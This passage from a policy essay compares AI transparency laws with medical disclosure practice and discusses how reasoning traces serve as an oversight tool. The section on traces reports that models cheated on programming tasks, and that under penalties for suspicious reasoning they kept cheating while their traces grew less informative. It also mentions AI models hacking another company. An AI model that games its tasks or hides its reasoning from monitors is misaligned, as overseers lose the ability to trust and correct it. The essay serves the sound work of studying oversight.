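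This experiment also gives good reason to take the medical evidence seriously. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, and many of the wrong answers were fluent and well argued. Doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study had much the same trouble with explanations that contained many correct facts but accompanied a wrong finding. AI companies face time pressure as doctors in a full clinic do, because a review that delays a release costs money and may let a competitor release first. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds that when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, companies tend to put the release first.

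In one respect, disclosure should work better for frontier AI than it did in hospitals. Staff at the Midas Project, a watchdog group, read companies' frameworks closely and track every change. In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had classed as a high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Whether or not the allegation is correct, the group could not have made it without a published framework. California's letter defending the model cards had no example of a reader using a card to challenge a vendor.

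But expert readers outside the company see only what the developer publishes, and all three states let developers redact trade secrets and security details. In Illinois, auditors would see the unredacted versions, though the engrossed text lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to read them on site.

### Reasoning traces as an oversight tool

A frontier model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before it answers, is its closest equivalent to a clinical rationale. Physicians read a rationale to decide whether an answer is right, but developers use safety monitors, often other AI models, to scan traces for signs that a model is cheating on its task or planning something forbidden.

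The best-known case for preserving traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several competing companies. They argue that current models need written steps to work through hard problems, so a complicated plan to do harm would probably leave some sign in the text. They also warn that new training methods might make traces harder to read, and that new designs might let models reason without writing anything down. Developers should therefore measure how informative their models' traces remain, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model.

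The early evidence was encouraging. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared a monitor that read a model's reasoning traces with one that saw only its actions. On two common ways of cheating in programming tasks, the monitor with the traces caught 95% of cases and the other caught 60%. Most clinical trials did not compare reviewers with and without the explanation, and none of those that did found such a large gain. An AI monitor reads every trace and does not get tired, which may explain part of the difference. It also had an easier task than judging a diagnosis, because the model had often described its misconduct openly.

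Baker and colleagues also found that when a model was penalised for suspicious reasoning, it could keep cheating while its traces became less informative. They advised developers not to apply strong pressure to make traces look good. A vendor that trains a model to write rationales that doctors like may cause a similar problem, although hospitals have no direct equivalent.

Less reassuringly, Young's tests showed that a trace can omit a hint the model followed, and Xu and colleagues found that most models hardly needed their written reasoning to answer medical questions. These findings are compatible with Baker's, because a model may need written steps for a long programming task but not for a multiple-choice question it can answer at once. In December 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that monitors generally did better with traces than with actions and outputs alone, and that longer traces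 were easier to monitor.

A trace that reveals misconduct is good evidence of a problem, but a clean trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. It makes sense for developers to keep full traces, not just summaries, and give auditors access to them. Auditors should also repeat the comparison of audits with and without traces on each major new model, because a high catch rate on last year's model would not show that this year's traces are equally informative.

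### Whether disclosure is worth having without a test

Supporters of transparency laws can accept most of the medical evidence and still defend a mandate that catches few errors itself. An auditor needs a written commitment to audit against, and the Illinois audit depends on documents the same act requires. Disclosure also helps establish liability. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations or lawsuits. The Texas case against Pieces rested on a published error rate.

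Disclosure can also lead to stricter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law and could serve as a model for Congress. On this view, a modest law is worth passing because it gives regulators experience and later legislators something to amend. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is some evidence for this, although the company made it only in response to a hack.

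Critics reply that a published document makes a company look supervised even when nobody has checked its safeguards. Green similarly argues that a human supervisor can legitimise a flawed algorithm. The Midas Project complains that AI companies write the standards for their own work and assess it themselves. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance, but that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent".

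There is little sign that the public feels falsely reassured. The Straits Times cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Officials may be easier to satisfy. Basu writes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of safety failures, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, treated it as mission accomplished. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and signed the accord, called it only "a start".

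The experience in medicine supports a limited version of the supporters' case. Disclosure can lead to testing, but there is no guarantee that it will. The US model cards lasted less than two years, with no public record of who had used them. New York dropped its audit requirement before its law took effect, while Illinois adopted one. A disclosure law is more likely to survive and improve if it also requires a record of how it is used, such as which documents regulators read, what they asked the developer and what the developer then changed.

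From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, the first report could be nearly empty, even though it covers the year in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. Similarly, the Department of Veterans Affairs had no reports of errors involving AI chat tools, but the reporting form had no category for such errors.
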